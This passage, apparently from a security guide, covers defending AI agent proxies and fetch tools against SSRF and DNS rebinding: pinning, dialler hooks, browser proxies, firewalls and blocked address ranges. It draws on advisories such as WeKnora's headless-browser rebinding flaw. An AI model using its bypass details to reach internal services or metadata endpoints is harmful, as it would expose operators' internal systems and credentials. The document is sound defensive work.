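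Pinning is guaranteed to work only if the code that opens the socket cannot look up a name. Many such functions accept either a hostname or an address, so one careless edit can bring the second lookup back. ssrfguard avoids this by dividing the work among three functions. One checks the URL without using the network, one does the lookup and tests every answer, and one opens the connection. The connecting function receives only addresses, so it has no name to look up.

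### Keeping the hostname for everything else

A tempting shortcut is to write the tested address into the URL, so that the program fetches https://203.0.113.10/ and needs no change to its HTTP client. But several later steps need the hostname:

| Where the hostname belongs | What happens if the address replaces it |
|---|---|
| Host header | A server with several sites can't tell which one the client wants |
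| TLS server name | The TLS standard doesn't allow an IP address in this field, so the client omits it, and a shared server may present the wrong certificate |
| Certificate verification | The client looks for 203.0.113.10 in the certificate and normally doesn't find it |
| Choice of secret | The proxy has no secret listed for 203.0.113.10 |
| Connection reuse | The client may treat two hostnames at one address as the same server |

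Restoring the Host header is enough for plain HTTP, but an HTTPS request will usually still fail. A developer may then turn off certificate verification to get the request through, which removes the main protection for an injected secret. ssrfguard's documentation describes a similar mistake, in which passing the address to TLS disables hostname verification without any error. ssrfguard's tests read the server name from the network traffic to make sure this hasn't happened.

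Verifying the certificate against the address instead of the hostname leaves the proxy exposed to false DNS answers. Some certificate authorities issue certificates for IP addresses, so an attacker who controls the machine at 198.51.100.7 can get one for that address. If a false DNS answer then leads the proxy there, the certificate matches the address and the proxy sends the secret. Verifying against files.partner.example would prevent this, because the attacker's certificate doesn't cover that name.

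### nono and Codex

The nono sandbox's proxy, which relays CONNECT tunnels without decrypting them, pins every connection. Its filter looks up the hostname once and tests all the addresses in the answer. If the host passes, the filter returns those addresses with its decision; otherwise it returns an empty list, so the calling code has no address to connect to. In a comment, nono's developers write that callers "MUST" connect to the returned addresses and not look up the name again.

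nono's connector follows that instruction. It sends the client a 403 error if the filter refuses the host and a 502 error if the list of addresses is empty. Otherwise it tries the addresses in order, allowing 30 seconds for each, and starts relaying data once a connection opens. The function that opens the socket also receives the hostname, but uses it only in error messages. The program in the sandbox runs TLS itself and still has the original hostname, so the pin doesn't interfere with certificate verification.

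A failed lookup doesn't reopen the gap either. The filter may approve a hostname that has no addresses, but the connector then stops with the 502 error. When a lookup failed in the url_guard.rs code described earlier, the request continued and the client did its own lookup.

nono's weakness is the test it applies to the addresses. It refuses only the link-local range, which contains 169.254.169.254, and the developers' own tests expect a hostname that resolves to 10.0.0.1 to pass. If files.partner.example resolves to 10.0.0.5, nono connects to exactly the address it checked, which is the internal service.

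nono also looks up the hostname before checking the allowlist, so a hostile program can leak data through DNS queries even when nono refuses the connection. The pseudocode prevents this by approving the name before looking it up. Permit.io, which sells access controls for software, says on its *Security* page that its egress proxy for agents also makes no lookup until a rule has authorised the request.

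Codex has a broader check, but its documentation doesn't describe pinning the checked address. Its proxy refuses a hostname if the lookup fails, times out or returns a non-public address. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that this check only reduces the risk of rebinding, and that fully preventing it would require pinning the addresses "through the transport layer", down to the code that opens the connection. *codex-network-proxy*, a README for the Codex proxy distributed by zerobox, another sandbox project, gives a similar warning. Both documents advise anyone who expects hostile DNS to restrict traffic at a lower layer too, and the README suggests a firewall or a company's own proxy.

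The warning has the same wording in two versions of OpenAI's page. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers another way to configure Codex, describes the block on local and private addresses as a defence against rebinding and doesn't mention pinning. Since none of these pages documents pinning, operators should assume the gap remains unless a release note or their own test with a changing DNS answer shows otherwise.

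With default settings and an approved hostname, the two designs should behave as follows:

| DNS answers for the hostname | nono | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Always 169.254.169.254 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Always 10.0.0.5 | Connects to 10.0.0.5 | Refuses |
| Public for the check, then 169.254.169.254 | Connects to the public address | May connect to 169.254.169.254 |
| Public for the check, then 10.0.0.5 | Connects to the public address | May connect to 10.0.0.5 |

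For an operator who mainly wants to protect internal services, Codex's check is probably more useful than nono's today. An attacker can reach 10.0.0.5 through nono with a permanent DNS record, but through Codex the attacker has to win a race between the check and the connection. nono's developers could fix their problem by adding address ranges to an existing test, while Codex's developers would have to change how the proxy opens connections.

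### Giving the library an address in advance

Most programs let an HTTP library make their connections, so pinning means giving that library the checked address without changing the URL. The widely used library curl supports this through its CURLOPT_RESOLVE option. The program supplies an entry such as "files.partner.example:443:203.0.113.10", and curl uses that address instead of looking up the hostname. The URL still contains the hostname, so the Host header and the TLS steps work as usual.

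nr-vault's *ADR-026* (2026) is a design record for adding this kind of pin to an existing program. nr-vault manages secrets for websites built with TYPO3, a content management system, and isn't agent software. Its HTTP client already looked up each host and refused internal addresses. A comment in the code had warned from the start that curl might look up the name again, and left pinning as a later task.

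The developers added a step that runs before every outgoing request:

1. It looks up the IPv4 and IPv6 addresses of the host.
2. It tests each address and rejects the request if any is dangerous.
3. It gives the safe addresses to curl through CURLOPT_RESOLVE.
4. curl connects to one of them without a lookup of its own.

The pin depends on curl. nr-vault uses Guzzle, a PHP library that normally sends requests through curl but falls back on another component, StreamHandler, if the server lacks PHP's curl extension. StreamHandler ignores curl's options, including the pin. The request still succeeds, but PHP looks up the hostname again and may connect to an address that nr-vault never checked.

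nr-vault logs a warning when the curl extension is missing, and the test for dangerous addresses still runs, so a hostname that always resolves to 10.0.0.5 can't get through. Rebinding can. A program that handles secrets would do better to refuse to start without curl than to rely on someone reading the log. The project's integration tests wouldn't catch the problem either. They check that every client includes the pinning step, which is true even when StreamHandler goes on to ignore the result.

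Even when the extension is present, the pinning step also lets a request through without a pin if the lookup fails. This apparently leaves curl to try the lookup again, as in url_guard.rs. Refusing the request, as nono's connector does, would be safer.

### Replacing the library's resolver

Some libraries let a program supply its own resolver, the function that turns a hostname into addresses. This function can look up the addresses, check them, and return only those that pass. The library then connects to one of them.

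agnt_tools' *ssrf.rs*, from a set of tools for agents written in Rust, describes a change to this design. Version 0.2 looked up the host, tested the addresses and passed the URL to ureq, an HTTP library that did a second lookup. A security review for version 0.3 identified the flaw, and the developers replaced ureq's resolver with their own. Their function compares the hostname with a list of forbidden metadata names and, if the operator has set one, with an allowlist. It then looks up the name, tests every address and returns the list to ureq, which calls the function once for each connection attempt.

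entelix_tools' *dns.rs*, from another Rust toolkit, does the same for a library called reqwest. Before this, the toolkit's allowlist checked only the hostname in the URL, and reqwest did the first and only lookup when it connected. The new resolver tests the addresses from that lookup.

Replacing the resolver is safer than supplying addresses in advance, if the library allows it. curl does an ordinary lookup for any host and port without a supplied address, so if one is missing, curl may connect to an address the proxy never checked. A custom resolver handles every lookup the client makes, including those for retries and redirects, and if it returns an error, the client has no address to connect to.

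A custom resolver can't do all the checking. ureq's resolver receives the host and port but not the scheme, so agnt_tools checks elsewhere whether a URL uses http or https. Some libraries also skip the resolver when the URL contains a literal IP address. With hyper, the library underneath reqwest, a request for http://169.254.169.254/ never reaches a custom resolver, so the program has to test literal addresses separately.

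ssrfguard works at a lower level and replaces the code that opens connections in two Python HTTP libraries. In version 0.3.0, its complete clients enforced a list of allowed hostnames, but the connection code they were built on did not. Developers who used that code in a connection pool of their own got pinning without the allowlist. Version 0.4.0 added the missing check.

### Answers that mix public and internal addresses

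If files.partner.example resolves to both 203.0.113.10 and 10.0.0.5, Permit.io's proxy, agnt_tools and nr-vault reject the whole connection. entelix_tools removes the private address, 10.0.0.5, gives reqwest the public one, and refuses the connection only if no address is left.

Both policies close the gap. nr-vault's developers justify rejection by the risk that curl might pick the internal address, 10.0.0.5, but curl can't do that if it receives only the filtered list.

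The better argument for rejecting an answer that mixes public and internal addresses is that rejection reveals a likely attack, since a public service has little reason to publish an internal address. Rejection also protects against later mistakes, such as a retry that goes back to the unfiltered list. entelix_tools reports blocked addresses only when no allowed address remains, so an attacker can probe it with mixed answers without causing an error.

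Filtering out internal addresses keeps legitimate services working when their DNS responses also include external ones. A company may publish both under one name, knowing that outside clients will fail to reach the internal address and use the external one. If the proxy rejects the whole response instead, the agent can't use that service. The failure may also be intermittent, and therefore hard to diagnose, if the company's DNS servers return only some of the addresses each time.

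For a proxy with an exact allowlist, rejecting the whole DNS answer and logging it is the better default, because the operator chose every hostname on the list and can ask the partner to correct its records. A tool that fetches arbitrary web pages will encounter more misconfigured DNS records, so filtering is reasonable there if the tool logs the addresses it removes.

Operators sometimes need an exception, for instance to reach a model server on the same machine. entelix_tools lets them exempt an individual address, but its resolver stores only the address, not the hostname or port it was exempted for. Once an operator exempts 127.0.0.1, the resolver accepts that address for any hostname, and only the separate hostname allowlist can limit which hostnames use the exemption. An exception that applied only when files.partner.example resolved to 10.0.0.5 would be narrower.

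### Retries and IPv6 fallback

If the first address doesn't answer, the program can try another from the same list, since every address on it has passed the check. It must not fall back to handing the library the hostname for an ordinary connection.

nono's connector tries one address at a time and can be slow. If a hostname has an IPv6 address that the network can't reach, the connector may wait 30 seconds before trying IPv4. An attacker who publishes ten unresponsive addresses could keep one request waiting for five minutes, so a proxy should also limit the total time.

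Happy Eyeballs avoids most of the delay and works with pinning, as long as every address in the race comes from the tested list. The program has to test late-arriving addresses before adding them.

To reject answers that mix public and private addresses, a program has to wait for both the IPv6 and IPv4 answers before it connects, which slows the connection somewhat. Otherwise, if a public IPv6 answer arrives first, the program may already have connected by the time the IPv4 answer arrives with the private address 10.0.0.5.

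A DNS lookup can also hang. The standard lookup function, getaddrinfo, has no time limit that a program can set, so a hostile DNS server can tie up the program by responding slowly. Version 0.2.0 of ssrfguard added an alternative resolver with a deadline. If the lookup misses the deadline, the program should refuse the request, as Codex does.

### Connections that outlive the DNS answer

HTTP clients usually keep a connection open after a request and reuse it for the next request to the same host. This avoids a new TCP connection and TLS handshake, but the connection can outlast the DNS answer that led to it.

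ssrfguard includes a demonstration of this with a real DNS server running on the developer's machine. The server first gives the address of a local test service, which the demonstration's policy permits, and then changes its answer to 169.254.169.254. The client makes three requests:

1. The first causes one lookup, connects to the test service and succeeds.
2. The second reuses the open connection. It succeeds without a lookup, although the DNS answer has changed.
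3. The third causes a new lookup. The client receives 169.254.169.254 and refuses to connect.

The second request is safe because an open socket stays connected to the machine at the checked address, and a DNS change can't redirect it. Looking up the name again before each reuse would add DNS queries without changing where the data goes.

The operator's rules, however, can change while a connection is open. If an operator removes files.partner.example from the allowlist, a program that approves the hostname only when it connects may keep using the old connection. ssrfguard checks the URL for every request and the address for every new connection. The URL check takes about 4 microseconds for an ordinary hostname, while the HTTP library httpx takes roughly 170 microseconds to process each request, so skipping the check would save little time.

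A proxy can't repeat that check inside a tunnel it doesn't decrypt. Permit.io's *Security* page warns that after an operator revokes an agent's access, traffic in such a tunnel continues until the client closes the tunnel or an idle timeout ends it. A busy tunnel may never become idle, so an operator who needs revocation to take effect sooner can have the proxy decrypt the traffic or set a maximum lifetime for every tunnel.

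The client also has to track which hostname each open connection belongs to. If a program has replaced hostnames with addresses, the client may treat files.partner.example and another site on the same content network as one server. It could then send a request for one site, including the secret, over a connection whose certificate it verified for the other. Indexing connections by scheme, hostname and port prevents this.

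### When a pinned address stops working

A pin should last for one connection attempt, or at most until the DNS answer expires, because the address may later stop working or belong to someone else.

If every address on the list fails, the program should start again with a new lookup and test all the new addresses. An attacker gains nothing by making the first connection fail, because the program can connect only to an address that passes the test. The program should limit how often it repeats this.

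PraisonAI's delayed webhooks need the same treatment. An address pinned when the user submits the job could be out of date an hour later, so the program should look up and test the webhook's hostname just before sending the request. A check at submission is still useful for giving the user an early error, but the program can't rely on it.

A pin set with CURLOPT_RESOLVE can last longer than the developer intended. By default, curl keeps the supplied entry for as long as it keeps its DNS cache, regardless of the original record's TTL. A plus sign at the start of the entry makes it expire like an ordinary cached answer. nr-vault's pinning step runs for every request, so it supplies fresh addresses each time it resolves the host.

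Firewalls that permit traffic by address have this problem too. OpenAI provides an example Codex container with a firewall built from an allowlist, but describes it as only a starting point. It recommends that operators who depend on domain rules refresh the addresses according to their TTLs or use a firewall that follows DNS answers. Each refresh should include the test for internal addresses, or the firewall may add an internal address such as 10.0.0.5 to its list.

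### Redirects

A redirect contains a new URL, so the program has to return to the first line of the pseudocode. The old pin applies only to files.partner.example, so it has no effect on a redirect to a different host.

With CURLOPT_RESOLVE, it is safest to turn off curl's automatic redirects. The program can then read each redirect itself and call its own fetch function again. If curl follows the redirect internally, it does an ordinary lookup for the new hostname, and the program can't test the result.

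After a redirect, a custom resolver tests the new address automatically, but it may not repeat the other checks. agnt_tools can apply its allowlist inside the resolver, so a redirect to an unlisted host fails. If a program checks its allowlist only before calling the library, a redirect can take it to any public host. A resolver also can't detect a redirect from https to http on the same host, which would send the next request unencrypted.

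A proxy needs to decide separately at each step of a redirect chain whether to send secrets. ssrfguard removes credentials when a redirect leads to a different origin, meaning a different scheme, hostname or port. A proxy that injects credentials can follow the same rule by choosing the secret again for each URL. It also needs to limit the number of redirects, because two servers can redirect to each other forever.

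An explicit proxy that only forwards requests returns the redirect to the agent's program. If the program follows the redirect, it sends a new request through the proxy, and that request goes through approval, lookup and testing like any other.

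## Checking the address as the connection is made

Pinning fixes the address before the networking library starts to connect. A connection-time check instead lets the library look up the address, then tests it in the code or network layer that opens the socket. If the operator's rules forbid the address, the connection fails.

Suppose files.partner.example resolves to 203.0.113.10 for an early check and to 10.0.0.5 when the HTTP client does its own lookup. A pinned client skips the second lookup. With a connection-time check, the client does the second lookup and receives 10.0.0.5, but the check blocks that address before the client connects.

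The connection-time check usually takes less code. The library still handles retries and the choice between IPv6 and IPv4, and the check runs on every address the library tries, including after a redirect. It also covers literal IP addresses, which some libraries never pass to a custom resolver. But the check normally receives only an address and a port, so it can refuse 10.0.0.5 but can't determine whether 198.51.100.7 belongs to files.partner.example.

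### Go's Control hook

The Go programming language has a convenient place for this check. Its standard dialler, the component that opens connections, has an optional setting called Control, which holds a function that the developer supplies. agwa.name's *Preventing Server Side Request Forgery in Golang* (2019), by Andrew Ayer, explains how to use it. A connection then goes as follows:

1. The HTTP client asks the dialler for a connection to files.partner.example:443.
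2. The dialler looks up the hostname.
3. For each address it tries, the dialler creates a socket and calls the Control function with the IP address and port.
4. If the function returns an error, the dialler abandons that attempt without contacting the address.
5. Otherwise, the dialler connects the socket to that address.

According to Go's documentation, the call happens "after creating the network connection but before actually dialing". This wording confused at least one of Ayer's readers. Ayer replied that "network connection" here means a socket that isn't yet connected.

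Ayer's function allows only TCP connections to public addresses on ports 80 and 443. The port rule is worth copying because it also stops a web tool from connecting to databases and mail servers.

The hook doesn't stop the DNS query, according to the pkg.go.dev documentation for an SSRF library that supplies a ready-made Control function. An allowlisting proxy must therefore still approve the hostname before it calls the dialler.

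The Control function also doesn't receive the hostname, which makes narrow exceptions difficult. If an operator exempts 10.0.0.5 for one partner's service, the exemption applies to every hostname that resolves there. The Go developers later accepted a proposal, recorded in Go's *net*, for a second version called ControlContext, which also receives the request's context, a set of values passed along with a call. A program can put the approved hostname in the context and have ControlContext accept 10.0.0.5 only for files.partner.example.

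### Equivalents in other languages

libcurl, the library behind curl, has a similar hook called CURLOPT_OPENSOCKETFUNCTION. It passes the chosen address to the developer's function, which either creates the socket or refuses.

The nearest equivalent in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, is the ConnectCallback setting on SocketsHttpHandler. It is easier to misuse because the callback receives a hostname and port instead of an address. The developer's code has to look up the address, test it and connect to that same address. If the code tests one address but then passes the hostname to the socket, the socket looks the name up again and may connect to an address that was never tested.

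In Node.js, the workflow-automation platform Activepieces replaces two built-in functions, dns.lookup and the one that connects a socket. According to Activepieces' *Network Security*, the first replacement rejects a hostname if any of its addresses is internal, and the second checks connections made directly to an IP address. Together they cover the common Node HTTP libraries without changes to the code that uses them. This protection for users' own code is off by default.

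### Checking after the connection opens

Some programs connect first, read the other machine's address from the open socket, and close the connection if the address is internal. This keeps the request and any secret from reaching the wrong machine, as long as the program checks before it sends anything. But by then the program has completed a TCP handshake with the internal service.

The handshake can still help an attacker map the internal network. If the port at 10.0.0.5 is closed, the attempt fails with a connection error, but if it is open, the connection succeeds and the program reports a forbidden address. Checking the address before connecting returns the same error in both cases.

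molecule-core, a server for AI agents' workspaces, had this problem until June 2026. *fix(security#2132/RC): SSRF fast-follow* (2026) moved its check from the open connection to Go's Control hook. A comment in the old code had already claimed that the check ran in Control, before the first packet went out, which wasn't true.

The test that came with the fix starts a real server on the machine's loopback address, asks the dialler to connect, and requires both an error and zero accepted connections. The second requirement matters because the old code would also have passed a test that checked only for the error. One reviewer found a remaining weakness in the hook. If it received a hostname instead of an address, it would look up the name itself and allow the connection if the lookup failed. Go's dialler shouldn't normally pass it a hostname, but refusing one would have no downside.

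To choose among a hostname's addresses, the Python library described in PyPI's *httpx secure* may open a plain TCP connection to an address the policy forbids and close it without sending data. It then checks the chosen address against the policy before opening a new connection to exactly that address for the request. This is a compromise, and the documentation states that the library doesn't promise to avoid all contact with forbidden addresses.

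### Soft Serve's mistaken comment

Soft Serve is a self-hosted Git server that sends webhooks to URLs that users supply. Its developers put their address check in DialContext, a function that Go's HTTP client calls whenever it needs a new connection. In a comment above it, they claimed that the check used the address from the client's own DNS lookup and so left no time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

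Go's HTTP client doesn't do a lookup before calling DialContext. It passes the hostname and port. The function therefore did this:

1. It separated the hostname from the port.
2. It looked up the hostname and took the first address.
3. It refused the connection if that address was internal.
4. It passed the original hostname and port to an ordinary dialler.

At step 4, the dialler looked up the hostname again. This is the same flaw as in PraisonAI's web_crawl, but with much less time between the two lookups. The check ran as the connection was being made, but not on the address the dialler then used.

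Mishra's *fix(ssrf): pin resolved IP in dial to prevent DNS rebinding* corrected the comment and changed the last step to pass the dialler the tested address and the port. This pins the address inside the connection function. An earlier change, *Merge commit from fork*, had moved Soft Serve's check into a shared package and also applied it to large-file transfers, so correcting one line repaired every client built from that package.

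Mishra also added a test that requests a connection to "localhost" and checks that it is refused. That test would have passed even before the fix, because the old code looked up "localhost", received a loopback address and refused it at step 3, before reaching the faulty step. To detect the flaw, a test has to return a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second, then confirm that nothing connects to the internal address.

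The function in the repaired *ssrf.go* still tests only the first address in the DNS answer. This is now safe because it connects only to that address, but it is a little fragile. If the first address doesn't respond, the function doesn't try the others, and if a hostname has both a public and an internal address, the result may depend on their order.

A Control hook on Soft Serve's dialler would have made the original code safe despite its second lookup, because the hook would have checked whatever address that lookup returned. The hook is therefore a useful backup even in a program that pins the address. A program can also avoid the mistake by using a function that doesn't accept hostnames. *Go feature* describes newer dialler methods, such as DialTCP, that accept only a parsed IP address and port, so the faulty line in Soft Serve wouldn't have compiled with DialTCP.

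### Kargo and the mixed answer

Kargo moves software releases through testing and production on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Its users can add steps that make HTTP requests from Kargo's central controller. Miggo's *GHSA-j94x-8wcp-x7hm*, a copy of the security advisory, explains that users could send these requests to the metadata service. The cloud providers' header rules offered no protection because one kind of step lets the user choose both the method and the headers, as a general-purpose agent proxy does.

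Kargo's developers added a function called SafeDialContext, which blocks link-local addresses. They chose to allow private addresses such as 10.0.0.5 because many users need to reach internal services.

The documentation for version 1.9.5, on pkg.go.dev's *net* (2026), states that the function looks up the hostname first and refuses to connect "if all resolved addresses are link-local". A hostname with only 169.254.169.254 therefore fails. A hostname with both 203.0.113.10 and 169.254.169.254 passes this test, since one address is acceptable. Whether that is safe depends on what the function does next, which the documentation doesn't specify:

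| What the function does after the lookup | Result for the mixed answer |
|---|---|
| Connects only to addresses that aren't link-local | Can't reach the metadata service |
| Tries every address in the answer | May reach the metadata service if 203.0.113.10 doesn't respond |
| Passes the hostname to an ordinary dialler | May reach the metadata service, either from the mixed answer or because the DNS answer has changed |

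The first reading is the most natural, because a function that removes forbidden addresses fails when none are left. But Soft Serve's comment sounded reassuring too, so an operator who depends on SafeDialContext should read the lines that open the connection, or test them. A suitable test uses a hostname with two addresses. One is a public address with a closed port, and the other is a spare link-local address on the test machine, where a small server counts connections and should record none.

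A Control hook doesn't need an "all" or "any" rule, because the dialler calls it separately for each address. Gophish, a tool that companies use to run practice phishing campaigns, has the same default policy as Kargo but enforces it with a dialler based on Ayer's article. If a hostname resolves to both 169.254.169.254 and a public address, the hook refuses 169.254.169.254 whenever the dialler tries it, and the dialler can still connect to the public address.

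### When a browser opens the socket

A dialler hook protects only connections that its own program opens. Many agent tools load pages in a headless browser, an ordinary browser engine that runs without a window, because modern web pages need a browser to display properly. The browser is a separate process that does its own DNS lookups and opens its own sockets.

WeKnora, Tencent's open-source system for answering questions from documents, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-30858. According to the advisory on Miggo, its web_fetch tool checked that a URL didn't lead to an internal address, then gave the unchanged URL to a headless browser, which looked up the hostname again. The researchers showed the attack with a DNS server that returned a public address to the first query and a loopback address to later ones. When they asked the agent to fetch a page, it returned the contents of a server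 on WeKnora's own machine. The attack sometimes needed several tries.

A Control hook in WeKnora's own code wouldn't have helped, since that code never opened the connection. Pinning only the first address wouldn't have helped either, because one page can make the browser contact dozens of other hosts for scripts, images and frames.

The usual remedy is to send all browser traffic through a local proxy that looks up each hostname, checks the addresses and connects to one that passed. ConnectOnion's *The URL Passed, but the Socket Was Still Unknown* (2026) describes an attempt to build this for an agent framework. Before writing the proxy, the team read Chromium's proxy rules and found that the browser bypasses a configured proxy for localhost and link-local addresses. The metadata service at 169.254.169.254 is link-local, so a web page could have sent the browser there without the request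 passing through the proxy.

Chromium has a setting that cancels these exceptions. The ConnectOnion team decided not to rely on it alone, because a browser extension, a company policy or a later Chromium release might restore direct connections. They plan to start small servers at private addresses, try every route a page could use to reach them, and require zero connections before release.

In the team's first test on a Mac, Chrome reached the proxy but never sent the required password, because Chromium ignores passwords in manual proxy settings. The design failed safely, since none of the private test servers received a connection, but the browser couldn't load anything. The team planned to fix this in its own build of the browser. As of late August 2026, the team had not yet enabled page navigation.

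ModPageSpeed, which optimises web pages and can convert them to text for AI crawlers, takes the browser off the network altogether. ModPageSpeed's *Air-Gapped Headless Rendering* describes the sequence:

1. The program puts Chrome in offline mode and tells it to pause every request. If either command fails, the program stops.
2. For each paused request, the program checks the host and the type of resource. It never fetches images, for example.
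3. It looks up the hostname and tests all the addresses.
4. It runs curl outside the browser, pinned to a tested address.
5. If the server redirects, the program goes back to step 2 for the new URL.
6. It gives the finished response to Chrome, which treats it like a page from its cache.

In this design, the browser has no proxy settings to misconfigure, but the program must reproduce much of what a browser normally does. That trade-off seems reasonable for a tool that only reads pages. An agent that logs in to sites, uploads files and holds live connections open probably needs the proxy.

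### Chained proxies

The program that checks an address may also send its traffic through another proxy. Many companies require this, and it can happen by accident. Go's default HTTP client uses whatever proxy is set in the environment variables (Go, 2011), and Ayer's sample code turns on the same behaviour.

Suppose the agent's proxy passes its requests to a company proxy at 10.0.0.20:

1. The agent's proxy looks up files.partner.example, receives 203.0.113.10 and approves it.
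2. It opens a connection to 10.0.0.20 and asks for files.partner.example:443.
3. The company proxy looks up the hostname, receives 10.0.0.5 and connects there.

The first proxy tested an address that was never used. Adding a Control hook there doesn't help, because the only address the hook receives is 10.0.0.20. The hook may well refuse that address as internal, and then the operator will add an exception to get the system working. From then on, the hook approves every request, wherever the company proxy sends it.

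The operator has three reasonable choices. The best is to have the last proxy, the one that connects to the outside server, check the address. If another team runs that proxy, the second choice is for the agent's proxy to ask it to connect to 203.0.113.10:443 instead of the hostname, and to keep the hostname for TLS inside the tunnel. This ties the connection to the checked address, but it fails if the other team's proxy has its own hostname allowlist. The third choice is to connect directly. ModPageSpeed does this by removing every proxy variable from curl's environment and telling curl to ignore proxies. Soft Serve's secure client also connects directly, since its code sets no proxy.

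Exceptions can cause the opposite problem by letting traffic bypass a proxy that would have stopped it. Programs commonly read a variable called NO_PROXY, which lists destinations to contact directly. The documentation for Convoy, a service that delivers webhooks, shows an example list that includes 10.0.0.0/8. With that entry, a webhook addressed to http://10.0.0.5/ would skip the forward proxy, which should have refused it. Such a list is reasonable for URLs the operator wrote, but not for URLs from users or agents.

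### Enforcement below the application

All of these application checks depend on traffic passing through the code that performs them. Activepieces warns that malicious code can bypass its Node.js guard by starting another process or using a compiled extension, and recommends a firewall or egress (outgoing traffic) gateway as the real boundary. OpenAI gives similar advice for Codex, but its concern is hostile DNS. Enforcing the restrictions at a layer below the application helps with both problems.

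A firewall on the machine checks each outgoing packet in the operating system's kernel, regardless of which library or tool created it. A subprocess normally runs as the same user and in the same container as its parent, so the same rules apply to it. A rule blocking 10.0.0.0/8 would have stopped both of PraisonAI's fetching tools from reaching 10.0.0.5 in every version, even while the developers were still fixing the tools one at a time.

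The firewall filters by address and port and normally has no record of the hostname the program asked for, so it can't enforce an allowlist of names or detect that a connection to 198.51.100.7 was supposed to go to files.partner.example. Blocking internal address ranges limits what the gap between the check and the connection exposes, but doesn't close it.

Where the rules apply also matters. Rules around the agent can force all its traffic through the proxy, but the proxy has wider access, and the gap is in the proxy. To contain a wrong connection target, the operator has to restrict the proxy's own outgoing traffic too. Two details commonly cause trouble:

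- The proxy's DNS resolver often has an internal address. The firewall needs an exception for that one address on port 53, not for the whole range.
- A firewall elsewhere on the network never handles traffic from the proxy to its own machine. On AWS, security groups, the usual cloud firewall, don't filter requests to the metadata service either. Both need a rule on the machine itself.

A network namespace is a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces and routes. If the namespace has no route to 10.0.0.5, no program inside it can connect to that address, including subprocesses, which start in the same namespace. Claude Code uses a namespace on Linux so that commands can reach the network only through its proxy. An operator can also put the proxy in a namespace that reaches the Internet but has no route to internal networks.

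The whole process should start inside the namespace, because Linux assigns namespaces to individual threads and moving only one thread of a Go program may not be enough. aojea (2021) reported that Go's dialler may try IPv6 and IPv4 in separate background tasks, and that a connection could therefore open from the original namespace.

### Smokescreen

The third option is a separate egress proxy, which handles outgoing traffic for many programs. The payments company Stripe built one, Smokescreen, so that nobody could use its webhooks to scan its internal network. According to Stripe's *Smokescreen*, each program usually identifies itself with a certificate. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list for that program, then resolves the hostname and checks that the address is public. *Smokescreen*, a short page summarising a talk by Andrew Bullen, reports that Stripe now also uses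 the proxy to control its AI agents' outgoing traffic.

Unlike a firewall, Smokescreen has both the hostname and the address, but its hostname rules apply only to the text in the request. Stripe warns that if an operator blocks malicious.com by name under an otherwise open policy, a program can still reach the site by its IP address, and recommends allowlists for this reason. NVD's *CVE-2022-29188* describes how a client could also get past the deny list for plain HTTP requests by putting square brackets around the hostname, until version 0.0.4 fixed it.

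Stripe's description doesn't specify whether Smokescreen connects to the same address it tested. As with any other proxy, an operator should confirm this by reading the code or by testing with a hostname whose DNS answer changes.

| Where the check runs | What it can test | What it can't test | Covers subprocesses and forgotten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialler hook | Address and port | The hostname, unless the program supplies it | No |
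| Firewall on the machine | Address, port, and often the user or container | The hostname | Yes |
| Network namespace | Whether a route exists | The hostname | Yes, if the whole process starts inside |
| Separate egress proxy | Requested hostname, address and port | Encrypted traffic inside a tunnel | Only if programs have no other way out |

The last row is the reason to combine Smokescreen with a firewall or namespace. If the firewall lets the agent's machine reach only Smokescreen, a program that ignores HTTPS_PROXY can't connect directly and instead produces an error that the operator can find and fix.

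## Which addresses to refuse

Pinning and connection-time checks both keep a program from connecting to an address it hasn't tested. But if the test wrongly accepts an internal address, the program will still connect to it.

Open WebUI, a self-hosted platform for working with language models, had this problem in 2026. It checked addresses when it validated a URL, when it resolved a hostname and when it opened a connection. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70485*, all three checks used Python's is_global property, which reports whether an address is in a globally routable range. An IPv6 address can be in such a range and still contain an internal IPv4 address, which some networks will extract and use. All three checks therefore accepted such an address, and on those networks any logged-in user could make Open WebUI fetch an internal page.

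### The special ranges

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which hands out blocks of Internet addresses, publishes registries of special-purpose address ranges. In the notation below, the number after the slash is the number of leading bits shared by all addresses in a range.

| Range | Kind | Reason to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | Private | Companies and homes use these for internal machines |
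| fc00::/7 | IPv6 unique-local | The IPv6 counterpart of the private ranges |
| 127.0.0.0/8, ::1 | Loopback | Leads to the proxy's own machine |
| 169.254.0.0/16, fe80::/10 | Link-local | Works only on the local network link, where most metadata services are |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Carrier-grade NAT | Internet providers use it between themselves and their customers, and some clouds and private networks use it internally |
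| 0.0.0.0/8, :: | Unspecified | Means "no particular address", but on Linux a connection to 0.0.0.0 reaches the same machine |
| 224.0.0.0/4, ff00::/8 | Multicast | Addresses a group of machines, never an ordinary web server |
| 198.18.0.0/15 | Benchmarking | Meant for testing network equipment, so any service there is internal |

IANA lists multicast addresses in separate registries, so a developer who copies only the special-purpose registries will miss them. A strict filter also refuses the ranges reserved for documentation, which include the example's 203.0.113.10, an address no real service has.

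Developers often rely on a library function to apply such a table, and the function may cover fewer addresses than its name suggests. Go's IsPrivate covers the three private IPv4 ranges and fc00::/7 but not carrier-grade NAT addresses. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55245* describes the result in Bifrost, an AI gateway that fetches images and documents from URLs in users' requests. Bifrost's test for public addresses let carrier-grade NAT addresses through.

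Before version 0.9.0, Open WebUI used a validation library to check whether each IPv6 address was private, but with an option that the library doesn't support for IPv6. The call produced an error, which the code treated as a "no". Tenable's *CVE-2026-45331* (2026) explains that every IPv6 address therefore passed. A single test with ::1, the IPv6 loopback address, would have revealed the bug.

### Where the metadata services are

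All the IPv4 addresses in the next table are outside the three private ranges, so testing only for those ranges does not protect any metadata service.

| Service | Address | Kind of address |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Google Cloud and Azure metadata | 169.254.169.254 | Link-local |
| AWS metadata over IPv6 | fd00:ec2::254 | Unique-local |
| AWS credentials for containers in its ECS service | 169.254.170.2 | Link-local |
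| Alibaba Cloud metadata | 100.100.100.200 | Carrier-grade NAT |
| Azure platform services | 168.63.129.16 | Ordinary public address |

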